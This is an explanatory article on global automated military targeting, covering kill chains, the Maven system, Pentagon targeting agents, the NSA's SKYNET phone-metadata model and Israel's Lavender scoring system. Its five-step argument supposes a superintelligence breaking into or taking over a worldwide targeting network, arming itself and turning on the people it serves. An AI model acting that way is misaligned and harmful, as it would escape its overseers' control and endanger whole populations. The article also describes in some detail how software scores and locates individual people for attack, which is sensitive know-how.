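# Superintelligence and Military Weapons: The Risk of a Global Automated Targeting System

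## What a global automated targeting system would be

A global automated targeting system is a hypothetical military network that could find, choose and attack targets anywhere on Earth, including specific people, with software making the decisions. No country has one, but armed forces own many of the components. Some AI risk researchers fear what would happen if a machine far more capable than any human controlled the whole system.

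The ambition to reach any target anywhere is older than the current wave of AI. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told a symposium that in the first quarter of the 21st century the Air Force would be able to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth." The line became an unofficial slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Fogleman had in mind a capability that human staffs would use, and looking at their work is the easiest way to see what automation would change.

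### Targeting and the kill chain

Targeting means choosing what or whom to attack and matching a weapon to it. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, something belongs on a target list only because of what it enables the enemy to do. The doctrine counts individuals as possible targets, alongside facilities, equipment, organizations and things with no physical form. NATO's *AJP-3.9* also includes persons and groups of people in its definition, though the United States has a formal reservation on that point and prefers a narrower definition tied to the function a target performs for the enemy. Deliberately killing a chosen person is therefore already an ordinary part of military targeting, with or without AI.

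Planners schedule attacks on targets they know about in advance. For targets that turn up late, the Air Force uses a sequence of six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. Suppose that a Serbian tank is hiding under trees during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo:

- *Find.* Controllers divert a U-2 spy plane to photograph a new area, and something that may be a tank shows up in the pictures.
- *Fix.* The plane beams its images to analysts at Beale Air Force Base in California. They confirm that the object is a tank and work out its exact position, for instance by comparing the picture with older ones that contain landmarks at known coordinates.
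- *Track.* Sensors keep the tank in view. If they lose it, the staff must go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
- *Target.* Officers at the air operations center in Vicenza, Italy, check the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose an aircraft and a weapon, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
- *Engage.* A pilot circling near the area receives the order and the coordinates, and attacks.
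- *Assess.* Cameras and later flights show what the weapon did. In Kosovo a full count required experts to visit the sites on the ground, because some of the "vehicles" that NATO had hit were decoys.

The tank is an illustration, but the route from California to Vicenza to the cockpit is real, and the magazine reports that the process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes. General John Jumper, who then headed the Air Force's combat command, wanted less than ten minutes between the order to look and the bombs landing. Speed mattered because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* explains, guided weapons had made fixed targets so vulnerable that opponents hid their forces or kept them moving. A staff that needs an hour will miss a target that appears only briefly. People reading, conferring and approving take up much of the time in such a chain, so the demand for speed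 easily leads to calls for automation.

Militaries can save minutes in other ways. Staffs can work on several steps at once. An armed drone that spots its own target nearly merges finding with fixing, and may need no lengthy approval before it fires. If any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, the single chain becomes a kill web, in which many chains are possible at the same time.

Someone still has to have the authority to approve an attack, and a military's command and control determines who does. Command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the command post with the best information about the situation should have authority to attack. The air commander may delegate that authority to subordinates, but certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the commander of the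 whole joint force. A fully automated system would have to take over this structure of permissions as well as the sensors and the weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Software can play two roles in the kill chain. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote its decision trees by hand. Newer versions learn from data and can search drone video, radar signals, phone calls and social media posts before ranking the options.

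In 2000, Jumper described a similar program that would work out the best mix of aircraft, weapons and refueling for a day's operations, then prompt the planner with "Do you want to do this or not?" Such a program would formally count as decision support. But if the planner nearly always answers yes and could not have produced the plan alone, the human contributes little, and the formal distinction between supporting a decision and making one is less informative than it seems.

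The formal difference between them is target selection. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, points out that selecting a target has many stages, and that people always perform some of them. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defense radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be, and the munition then selects the particular radar.

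A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if people take part in the earlier stages. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of government experts on such weapons, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group's chair explains that this includes systems that determine which objects to attack within a category of targets that people have chosen.

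### AGI and superintelligence

Autonomy is how much a machine may do without human approval, regardless of how intelligent it is. The Harpy has a great deal of autonomy and almost no intelligence, while a highly intelligent system that only answered questions would have almost no autonomy.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including military planning, hacking, and persuasion. AGI could in principle do the work of a targeting staff. A superintelligence might use the same weapons in ways that no human staff would think to try or to guard against.

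The word "AI" makes these systems easy to confuse. Wood and colleagues want debaters to avoid it as far as possible and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Evidence that face-matching software misidentifies people, for example, shows little about whether a superintelligence would obey its owners.

### Four properties

A global automated targeting system, then, is one that has all of the following.

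- *It links many kinds of weapon.* Missiles, drones, software attacks and the rest answer to one decision process, which can pick whichever suits the target. Separate forces that share a map and make their own decisions do not qualify.
- *It decides by machine.* Software settles on the target and commits the weapon, and no person approves the individual attack. People may have written the criteria beforehand, as they did for the Harpy.
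- *It has worldwide reach.* It can both find and hit targets in nearly any country. Brigadier General David Deptula described the first half of this in 2000: a constant watch over large parts of the world that would learn the normal pattern of activity and flag departures from it. Deptula thought it well in the future, and likely to need satellites.
- *It can select individuals.* It can tell one person from all others and attack that person, which is a harder task than recognizing a tank.

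The definition deliberately leaves open who or what directs the system, because a system with all four properties would be dangerous even in the hands of a dictator who had no superintelligence. Directing the system means deciding whose enemies it attacks and what the attacks are supposed to achieve, whereas "decides by machine" refers only to decisions about single attacks. A human staff might set the aims and leave the individual killings to software. People might instead switch the system on with fixed instructions that nobody could later revise, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would leave ordinary software in charge. Or a superintelligence might set the aims itself.

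### Four test cases

| Case | Many kinds of weapon | Decides by machine | Worldwide reach | Selects individuals | Directed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic anti-missile gun | No | Yes | No | No | Human staff |
| Drone campaign from a human-approved list | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Human staff |
| Nuclear early-warning network | No | No | Yes | No | Human staff |
| Skynet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Superintelligence |

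The simplest case of automated targeting is a shipboard gun such as the American Phalanx. Navies have used these guns for decades because an incoming missile leaves a crew no time to aim. The gun's radar detects an object, its computer determines whether the object threatens the ship, and the gun fires. A computer is therefore deciding when to use a lethal weapon, but its targets are missiles and aircraft within a few kilometers of one ship, so automated decisions alone cannot explain why the global system would be frightening.

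The drone campaign is harder to classify. In its usual form, officials approve a list of names, and a crew confirms that it has found the right person before firing. The campaign selects individuals, may cover several countries, relies mainly on one kind of weapon, and leaves the decision with people. If officials instead approve a description, such as armed men in a certain district, and the drone chooses whom to attack, it is an autonomous weapon by the UN chair's explanation. If they approve names, and the drone searches for a matching face and fires with no crew watching, it falls outside the UN description on the Lieber Institute's reading, because people preselected the targets. But the drone still judges whether the person it has found is the one on the list, so the four-property definition counts this as deciding by machine. If the match is a false positive (a person wrongly marked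 as a target), nobody is in a position to notice.

Early-warning networks use satellites and radars to watch for missile launches across the globe. They carry no weapons, although the nuclear forces they serve have several kinds, and leaders decide how to respond. They track missiles rather than people. These networks have only one of the four properties, yet if their operators believed a false alarm, the response could kill more people than any drone campaign, so the number of properties a system has does not measure how dangerous it is. The ability to select individuals adds a different kind of power. A ruler cannot sensibly use nuclear weapons against opponents in the capital, but could use a system that kills them one at a time without destroying the city.

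Skynet, the military computer network of the *Terminator* films, has all four properties. It turns on its makers, starts a nuclear war, fights the survivors with many kinds of machines, and sends a robot to kill a particular woman, Sarah Connor. Even Skynet has trouble identifying her. The robot has little more than her name and city, so it works through the phone book and kills other women called Sarah Connor first. The films are not evidence, but they show that the four properties fit together in one system. They also help explain why the subject was slow to be taken seriously. Until recently, according to *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, strategists could laugh AI futurists out of the room.

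No system outside fiction has all four properties. Current military networks connect many sensors and weapons, but they do not let machines make decisions on a worldwide scale.

### The argument in five steps

The case for taking the system seriously as a future danger runs as follows. People dispute every step.

1. *Armed forces are building the parts.* Few deny that they are building autonomous weapons, targeting software and long-range drones. The quarrel is over whether these are parts of one thing. If Wood and colleagues are right about the variety of military AI, an anti-missile gun and a program that ranks intelligence reports may have no more of a common destination than a toaster and a power station.

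2. *They are joining the parts.* Jumper thought in 2000 that connecting the sensors was the main task left, and that it needed no technological miracles. Against this, the U.S. Air Force expects enemies to cut its communications, and tells its units to be ready to fight out of contact with headquarters. That is a reason to avoid one central system. It is also a reason to build drones that can carry on without their operators, so it weakens this step and strengthens the next.

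3. *Human control thins.* Faster attacks, and more of them, leave less time for a person to judge each one. But governments can refuse to go down this road. The ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would rule out the fourth property in combination with the second.

4. *A superintelligence is added, or gets in.* A government might install one to gain an advantage, or one might break in. General-purpose AI has already come near the kill chain: Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces used the chatbot Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That is a long way from handing over command. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, expect an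 AI's own drive to arm itself to merge with national defense. Their expectation leans on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so that very different AIs would all seek it. Whether real systems would behave that way is contested.

5. *Catastrophe or tyranny follows.* The catastrophe might be a war that nobody intended, or an attack by an AI on the people it was supposed to serve; the tyranny might belong to the AI or to whoever controlled it. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, considers a "singleton", a single AI that takes over central decisions for whole organizations or societies, and allows for opposite outcomes. It could free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic new one.

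An argument that depends on many steps is weaker than it seems. If each of the five steps here had an 80 percent chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. (The 80 percent is an illustration; nobody has measured it.) But this calculation covers only one route to disaster, and others need fewer steps. Two automated forces could blunder into war without superintelligence, and a small group of people could seize a targeting system that ran on ordinary software. Both dangers would remain even for someone who rejected the fourth step entirely and so dismissed the risk of a machine takeover.

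## How sensors, software and weapons are joined

In the Kosovo example, the strike on the tank depended on a spy plane, a base in California and an operations center in Italy working in sequence, so a failure at any point could stop it. In a kill web, the staff can assign the target to another weapon if the nearest aircraft is short of fuel, or use another link if a radio link fails. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower think tank, argues that linear chains are difficult to scale and easy for an enemy to attack, whereas a web offers redundant paths through any compatible equipment.

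By 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was promoting an especially loose web of sensors and weapons. A field commander would put together a battle plan from whatever was available, and AI would help connect the pieces. Breaking Defense (2019) likened this to a child building a LEGO spaceship from a drawer of mixed pieces without a blueprint.

### One target in a kill web

Suppose a truck carrying a ballistic missile drives out of a tunnel in Iran during the American air campaign of 2026. The American military would deal with it using Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software program for intelligence and targeting.

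A drone may film a truck while a satellite takes a radar image of the same valley and an aircraft picks up a radio signal. The data arrive in different formats, from equipment made by different companies. Fusion means converting them to a common system of coordinates and times, then working out which reports concern the same object. Analysts used to do much of this by hand, sometimes from paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project behind Maven, recalls in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. By 2024 US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven.

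The next step is recognition. A computer-vision model trained on labeled pictures finds a pattern in the drone video that resembles a launcher and puts a yellow box around it. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, the software also gives each detection a confidence score. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the ranking step, in which commanders can have the system list targets by category and order them by strategic importance. The categories include people, such as senior enemy commanders, as well as equipment, such as missile batteries and radar stations.

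The chain becomes a web when the truck is paired with a weapon. Maven's recommendation algorithm compares the forces within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and it may recommend a Navy jet for a truck that an Air Force drone found. It can also suggest a munition and a direction of attack. A person picks an option, and an officer either approves the strike or passes the file to someone more senior. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user orders the strike from the same screen.

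A pilot or missile crew then carries out the attack. Drones and satellites observe the site again for the damage assessment, and software can turn the damage reports into a new target list within minutes. Machines do most of the sorting, matching and proposing, while people check labels, choose among options, approve attacks and carry them out.

### Earlier automated battlefields

Militaries first used computers for some of these steps in the 1950s. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an American air-defense network whose first center opened in 1958. Telephone lines carried radar data to about two dozen computer centers in North America. The computers turned the data into tracks, operators picked out intruders by pointing a light gun at a screen, and the computers calculated an interception course, which they could send directly to a fighter's autopilot or an anti-aircraft missile.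 SAGE worked technically, but its designers had built it to stop bombers. It could do nothing against an intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union had tested in 1957, before the first center opened.

Igloo White was an American attempt to automate attacks on supply routes. From 1968 to 1973, aircraft scattered microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, which North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Aircraft overhead relayed the signals to a computer center in Thailand, where analysts predicted each convoy's position and sent coordinates to jets. In some attacks, a computer released the bombs. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than American officials believed North Vietnam had, but photographs showed few wrecks. North Vietnamese troops had learned to fool the sensors, for example by playing recordings of engines.

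In October 1969, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff and former commander of US forces in Vietnam, nonetheless predicted that armies would locate, track and target their enemies almost instantly, using data links, computers and automated fire control. He thought this automated battlefield was no more than ten years away. He named the right components, but his date was off by decades, partly because the sensors of his time could detect a vibration but could not identify its source.

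### Maven and the Iran war

Computer vision made the forecast more plausible. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images Maxar collected in a day.

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region or specialty, now use the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and his office is extending it to cover supplies, readiness and budgets. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence." *Questions about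 DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the new name marks no technical milestone.

The Iran campaign, which began on February 28, 2026, was Maven's largest test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. After three weeks the pace was between 300 and 500 a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that US and Israeli forces together struck more targets per day in the opening days than in any earlier American or Israeli campaign in recent decades, and roughly twice as many as Israel struck in the first days of its bombardment of Gaza.

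Maven's contribution to this is harder to establish. Stanley said that the operation had "leveraged" Maven for its 13,000 targets, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*). The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on Maven's performance for Al-Monitor's (2026) report. Some of the first day's targets were probably on American lists long before the war, because air bases are fixed sites.

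CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, gives a similar figure. Well before the war, Central Command told the auditors that new data-sharing tools had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. Yet Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, described it in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. The two comparisons may not measure the same thing, and the tenfold figure is best understood as a claim about how fast a staff can process targets, which is only one of the limits on how many it can hit.

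The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 to the Iran war, but the exercises do not show how many people that war required.

In a real operation the same corps processed 55 targets a day, and its officers told GAO that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds, day and night. The military would run short of munitions long before it reached that rate. Stanley said the Iran war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. Other staff work is slower than target processing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the deliberate planning of daily air sorties still follows a decades-old 72-hour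 timeline.

Maven also makes mistakes, which is why analysts have to check its labels. Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, it identified objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time in US military tests. That figure may be out of date, since CSIS says the wider system has improved dramatically since then.

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. It was the worst known error of the war, and it may have had nothing to do with recognition. The school had once shared a compound with an Iranian military base. It had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but according to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show the building's civilian use. US officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error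 rather than new technology, and AI's part in the strike remains unclear.

Fusion does not protect against this kind of mistake. A vision model can correctly recognize a building that the database still lists as military, and software that combines 179 sources will pass on the old entry with the rest unless someone checks it. With several hundred targets a day, people have less time to check each entry.

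### Agents that look for targets

Most of Maven's vision models do one narrow job, such as finding vehicles. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are more general. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An anonymous official at the same agency says they made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but that figure relies on one official's estimate.

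In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a tool that uses AI agents. Agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out a series of steps without waiting for an instruction at each one. An officer has to ask a chatbot a question, but these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds," according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

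That makes it a decision-support system, much like the planning program General Jumper imagined in 2000. The agents still strongly influence what the commander considers, because a target or alternative they overlook may never appear among the options.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports two doubts about the project. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This is a weak objection to agents, which can write out intermediate steps or hand a calculation to an ordinary program. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network raised a more serious, practical doubt. The official said that offices all over the department are building their own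 agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

### Ukraine and China

Ukraine developed its own battle-management software. Delta, which began as a volunteer project, is a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers. Units can open it on ordinary laptops and tablets. Another program, Kropyva, helps artillery crews calculate their aim. A brigade can find a target with its own drone and hit it with its own guns, with little involvement from headquarters. The United States also gave Ukraine a version of Maven, which according to Vision of Humanity lacked sensitive information and the most advanced functions.

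China's military describes modern war as a contest between "systems of systems," in which the winner breaks the connections between the other side's forces. Its concept of multi-domain precision warfare calls for using a network with big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system, then striking them. In 2024 China created an Information Support Force to run its military networks, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited a brigade of AI-controlled vehicles and drones at an air show. A trade exhibit is poor evidence of what an army can do in war, and China publishes nothing comparable to the GAO's audits, so outsiders have trouble judging its progress.

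Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), of the research organization CNA, write that militaries around the world have tried to shorten the time from sensor to weapon and to make the process more flexible and resilient. Militaries with similar goals can still build separate and hostile systems, as they did with nuclear weapons.

### Are the networks becoming one?

The most ambitious effort to join sensors, software and weapons is the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, a 2019 concept for connecting the armed services, and later allies, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Officials first promoted it as a link from "every sensor-to-every shooter." A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes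 the current aim as a "network of networks." In the budget papers examined in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), officials still wrote of "fragmented deployments" that they hope to turn into a "globally interconnected environment."

Data is one obstacle to joining sensors, software and weapons, because many American weapons use formats that their makers control. Full command of a battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. The Pentagon's AI office told GAO that it will not build a single data store for the whole department.

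Weapons systems can also share a display more easily than they can share the data needed to fire. Defense.info's *From Kill Chain to Kill Web* describes air-defense systems that appear together on one display although each interceptor "depends on its own sensor" and must establish its own track before it can fire. A target's position on the display may be accurate enough to inform an officer but too old or imprecise to guide a missile. Two systems that share a display may therefore be unable to pass a target from one to the other, which a kill web requires.

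Enemies will jam the links as well. Video takes a lot of bandwidth, and soldiers near the front may have very little. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports on a new battlefield network that the Army hopes to give to 11 divisions by 2032. The radios and satellite links held up in tests in early 2026, but the testers did not push them to full capacity, and trials with degraded or broken connections were still to come. The Army was also trying out two software designs in two divisions. A unit that loses its link to headquarters must rely on its own sensors and weapons, so a network built to survive jamming will tend to split into smaller ones.

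Secrecy and rivalry also limit data sharing. American officials mark some data as closed to all foreigners, even when an ally needs it. If Australia and Japan each have a data-sharing agreement with the United States but not with each other, the United States cannot put them in the same network. Within the Pentagon, each service tends to pay for its own projects before joint ones. GAO's 2025 audit listed separate data-sharing efforts at eight combatant commands, besides those of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

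Several developments, however, make it easier to connect countries' systems. Palantir sells related software to many of the countries that would need to connect, and customers of the same company can exchange data more easily if their governments permit it. NATO signed a contract for its own version of Maven in March 2025, Britain's defense ministry is a large customer, and the Pentagon is working with the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a few other NATO and Asian allies. Officials told GAO that they worry about becoming locked in to one supplier. A flaw in the company's software could also do more damage as more armies depend on it.

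Translating between formats is also getting easier. In 2020 DARPA demonstrated STITCHES, software that generates a translator between two systems so that neither has to adopt the other's standard. ASDNews' *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) quotes the STITCHES manager as saying that new equipment must work with systems more than 40 years old, and that STITCHES lets old and new systems share data without upgrades. Current AI models can write much of this connecting code. Maven also includes a tool, based partly on a language model, that helps staff apply the rules for releasing intelligence to allies, a notoriously slow process.

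The technical barriers are therefore likely to fall faster than the political ones. AI can translate a radar's data format, but it cannot make Australia and Japan sign an agreement or make the Navy pay for an Army project. It also cannot get a signal through a jammed radio link, although it can help a unit keep fighting without the link. American headquarters will probably have a common display, but many of the networks beneath it will be only partly connected.

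### How many networks "global" would mean

A global automated targeting system, as defined here, must have worldwide reach but doesn't have to include every country's weapons. A single country could therefore build one without its enemies' cooperation. The United States is the closest, with seven regional commands that cover the world.

A network containing everybody's weapons would have to include the American, Chinese and Russian forces. Their governments will not join one voluntarily, since each is building its own network partly to defeat the others. That leaves at least three large rival systems. Countries such as Ukraine and Israel also have national systems, and they exchange data with allies but make their own decisions. The American-led group itself contains separate systems, since US nuclear forces and missile defenses have their own command systems and NATO has its own Maven. A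 realistic estimate is three blocs and perhaps a dozen or more networks, with good connections inside some blocs and almost none between blocs.

A person or machine that controlled the American network would gain very long reach but would still face armed rivals outside it. To command all the world's major weapons, an AI would have to gain control of each bloc's network separately or use one bloc's forces to defeat the rest.

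## How software picks out an individual person

A vision model can learn the shape of a missile launcher from photographs, but a fighter without a uniform looks like anyone else. To select individuals, an automated targeting system also needs records of who calls whom, where a phone is at night, and which chat groups its owner has joined. Software can infer from these records who someone is or what kind of person they are, but an attacker still has to find that person.

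### Three ways to target a person

The most familiar way to pick out a person is by known identity. Officials put a named person on a list, and the remaining work is to find him. Geographical Imaginations' *The Drone Papers* reproduces an intelligence summary from Afghanistan about a listed man code-named Objective Doody. At 7:41 one morning, electronic intelligence placed him in the Nad-e-Ali area. By 9:50 he was meeting five other men, and at 10:03 an operator confirmed his identity, which required "reasonable certainty" that he was a legitimate military target.

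In a signature strike, analysts decide what behavior is typical of a militant and attack people who fit that pattern, without needing to know their names. *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay published in the journal Radical Philosophy during Barack Obama's presidency, said the practice had recently been terminated. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece in The Jordan Times, says signature strikes made up most American drone strikes in Donald Trump's first term. If that is right, the practice had not ended for good. The opinion piece also blames a "semi-automated targeting matrix" for the deaths of a Yemeni man's relatives. The United States has admitted attacking people whose identities it did not know, but the writer inferred the software's role in this strike from the general American reliance on intercepted signals in Yemen.

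The third way is to score a whole population. Software rates each person by how closely they resemble known members of an enemy group, and everyone above a threshold becomes a possible target. Their names are usually known, unlike those of people targeted in a signature strike, so an army can work through the resulting list as it would one drawn up by officials.

Known-identity targeting requires a list of people and a way to locate each one at the moment of attack. A signature strike requires a pattern and a rule for how closely someone must match it, but often no separate way to locate the person, because the drone crew is already watching them. Scoring requires a model trained on examples, a threshold, and a way to locate the people it selects, as with any list.

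A person is very often located through a phone. Statewatch's *USA* quotes a report by The Intercept that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, used electronic surveillance as the primary method of finding targets for drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata," according to News Sniffer's *The NSA actually developed a program called 'Skynet'*. Metadata includes details of a call or message, such as the numbers, the time and the cell tower, but not its content.

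A phone is an imperfect way to identify or locate its owner. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that people in war zones change numbers and devices suddenly, and that estimating a phone's position from nearby cell towers is too inaccurate for a precise attack. The blog Geographical Imaginations (2015) describes how analysts used e-mails and call data to work out where a moving target was likely to be, but warns against mistaking this for total surveillance.

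### SKYNET and the phones of Pakistan

In June 2012, NSA analysts prepared a presentation on a program they had named SKYNET, like the network in the *Terminator* films. Al-Qaeda's senior leaders relied on couriers, and the analysts wanted to know whether they could find unknown couriers by looking for phones that behaved like those of known ones. The slides, which appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe the method in some detail.

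The analysts started with about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. For each, they computed 80 features from the metadata, including how many cell towers the phone had used, a rough measure of how much its owner traveled. Other signs of a courier were changing SIM cards often and, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, receiving calls without making any.

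They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to distinguish seven known courier phones from 100,000 phones chosen at random, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. To test it, they trained the model on six of the couriers and checked how highly it scored the seventh, repeating this until each courier had been held out once.

If the analysts accepted missing half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of everyone else. They then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

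A rate of 0.18 percent applied to 55 million people gives about 99,000 people, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), and a rate of 0.008 percent gives 4,400. Pakistan probably did not have 4,400 couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership, so most of the people above either threshold would have been innocent.

When the analysts ran the improved model on all 55 million phones, the NSA was already targeting 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one such phone. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track but called the results preliminary.

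Such a model can mistake a reporter for a courier, because both visit al-Qaeda members and their metadata looks much the same. Among phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had sources among the militants and went to meet them. The analysts labeled him a member of a terrorist group, which he denies.

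Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" in an Ars Technica article that Gorilla Radio Blog reposted as *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016). Ball argued in part that the analysts would have overstated the model's accuracy if they tested it on the same records they trained it on. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training data when testing the model, so this criticism probably doesn't apply.

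Ball's other objection, that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train or test a model, is much harder to answer. Finding about half of seven couriers is statistically consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 20 to 80 percent. The seven may also have resembled one another more than they resembled couriers in general. The extra examples came partly from phone numbers that analysts had kept because of how the phones traveled, so the model may have learned the analysts' idea of a courier.

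The article's headline goes further than the evidence. By its own estimate, American drones killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan over more than a decade. That is fewer than a model like this would flag at the 0.18 percent rate, so the United States cannot have attacked everyone flagged, and something else must have limited who was targeted. Nobody outside the government knows what threshold the NSA used in practice, or whether a SKYNET score ever led to a strike.

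### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Far more testimony exists about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. The main source is an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, available as the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The journalists interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

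In earlier wars, the officers said, the army reserved attacks on private homes for senior commanders, and built a file on each commander before approving the strike. After October 7 it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. It had not tracked most junior members, and its analysts could not build tens of thousands of files by hand.

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics among the 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a machine could use: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving often.

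At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. That number depended on the threshold, which depended partly on the demand for targets. A senior officer, whom the journalists call B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold," and that superiors shouted at the staff for more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defense workers.

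About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged 90 percent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's results without examining the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said was the most common kind of mistake.

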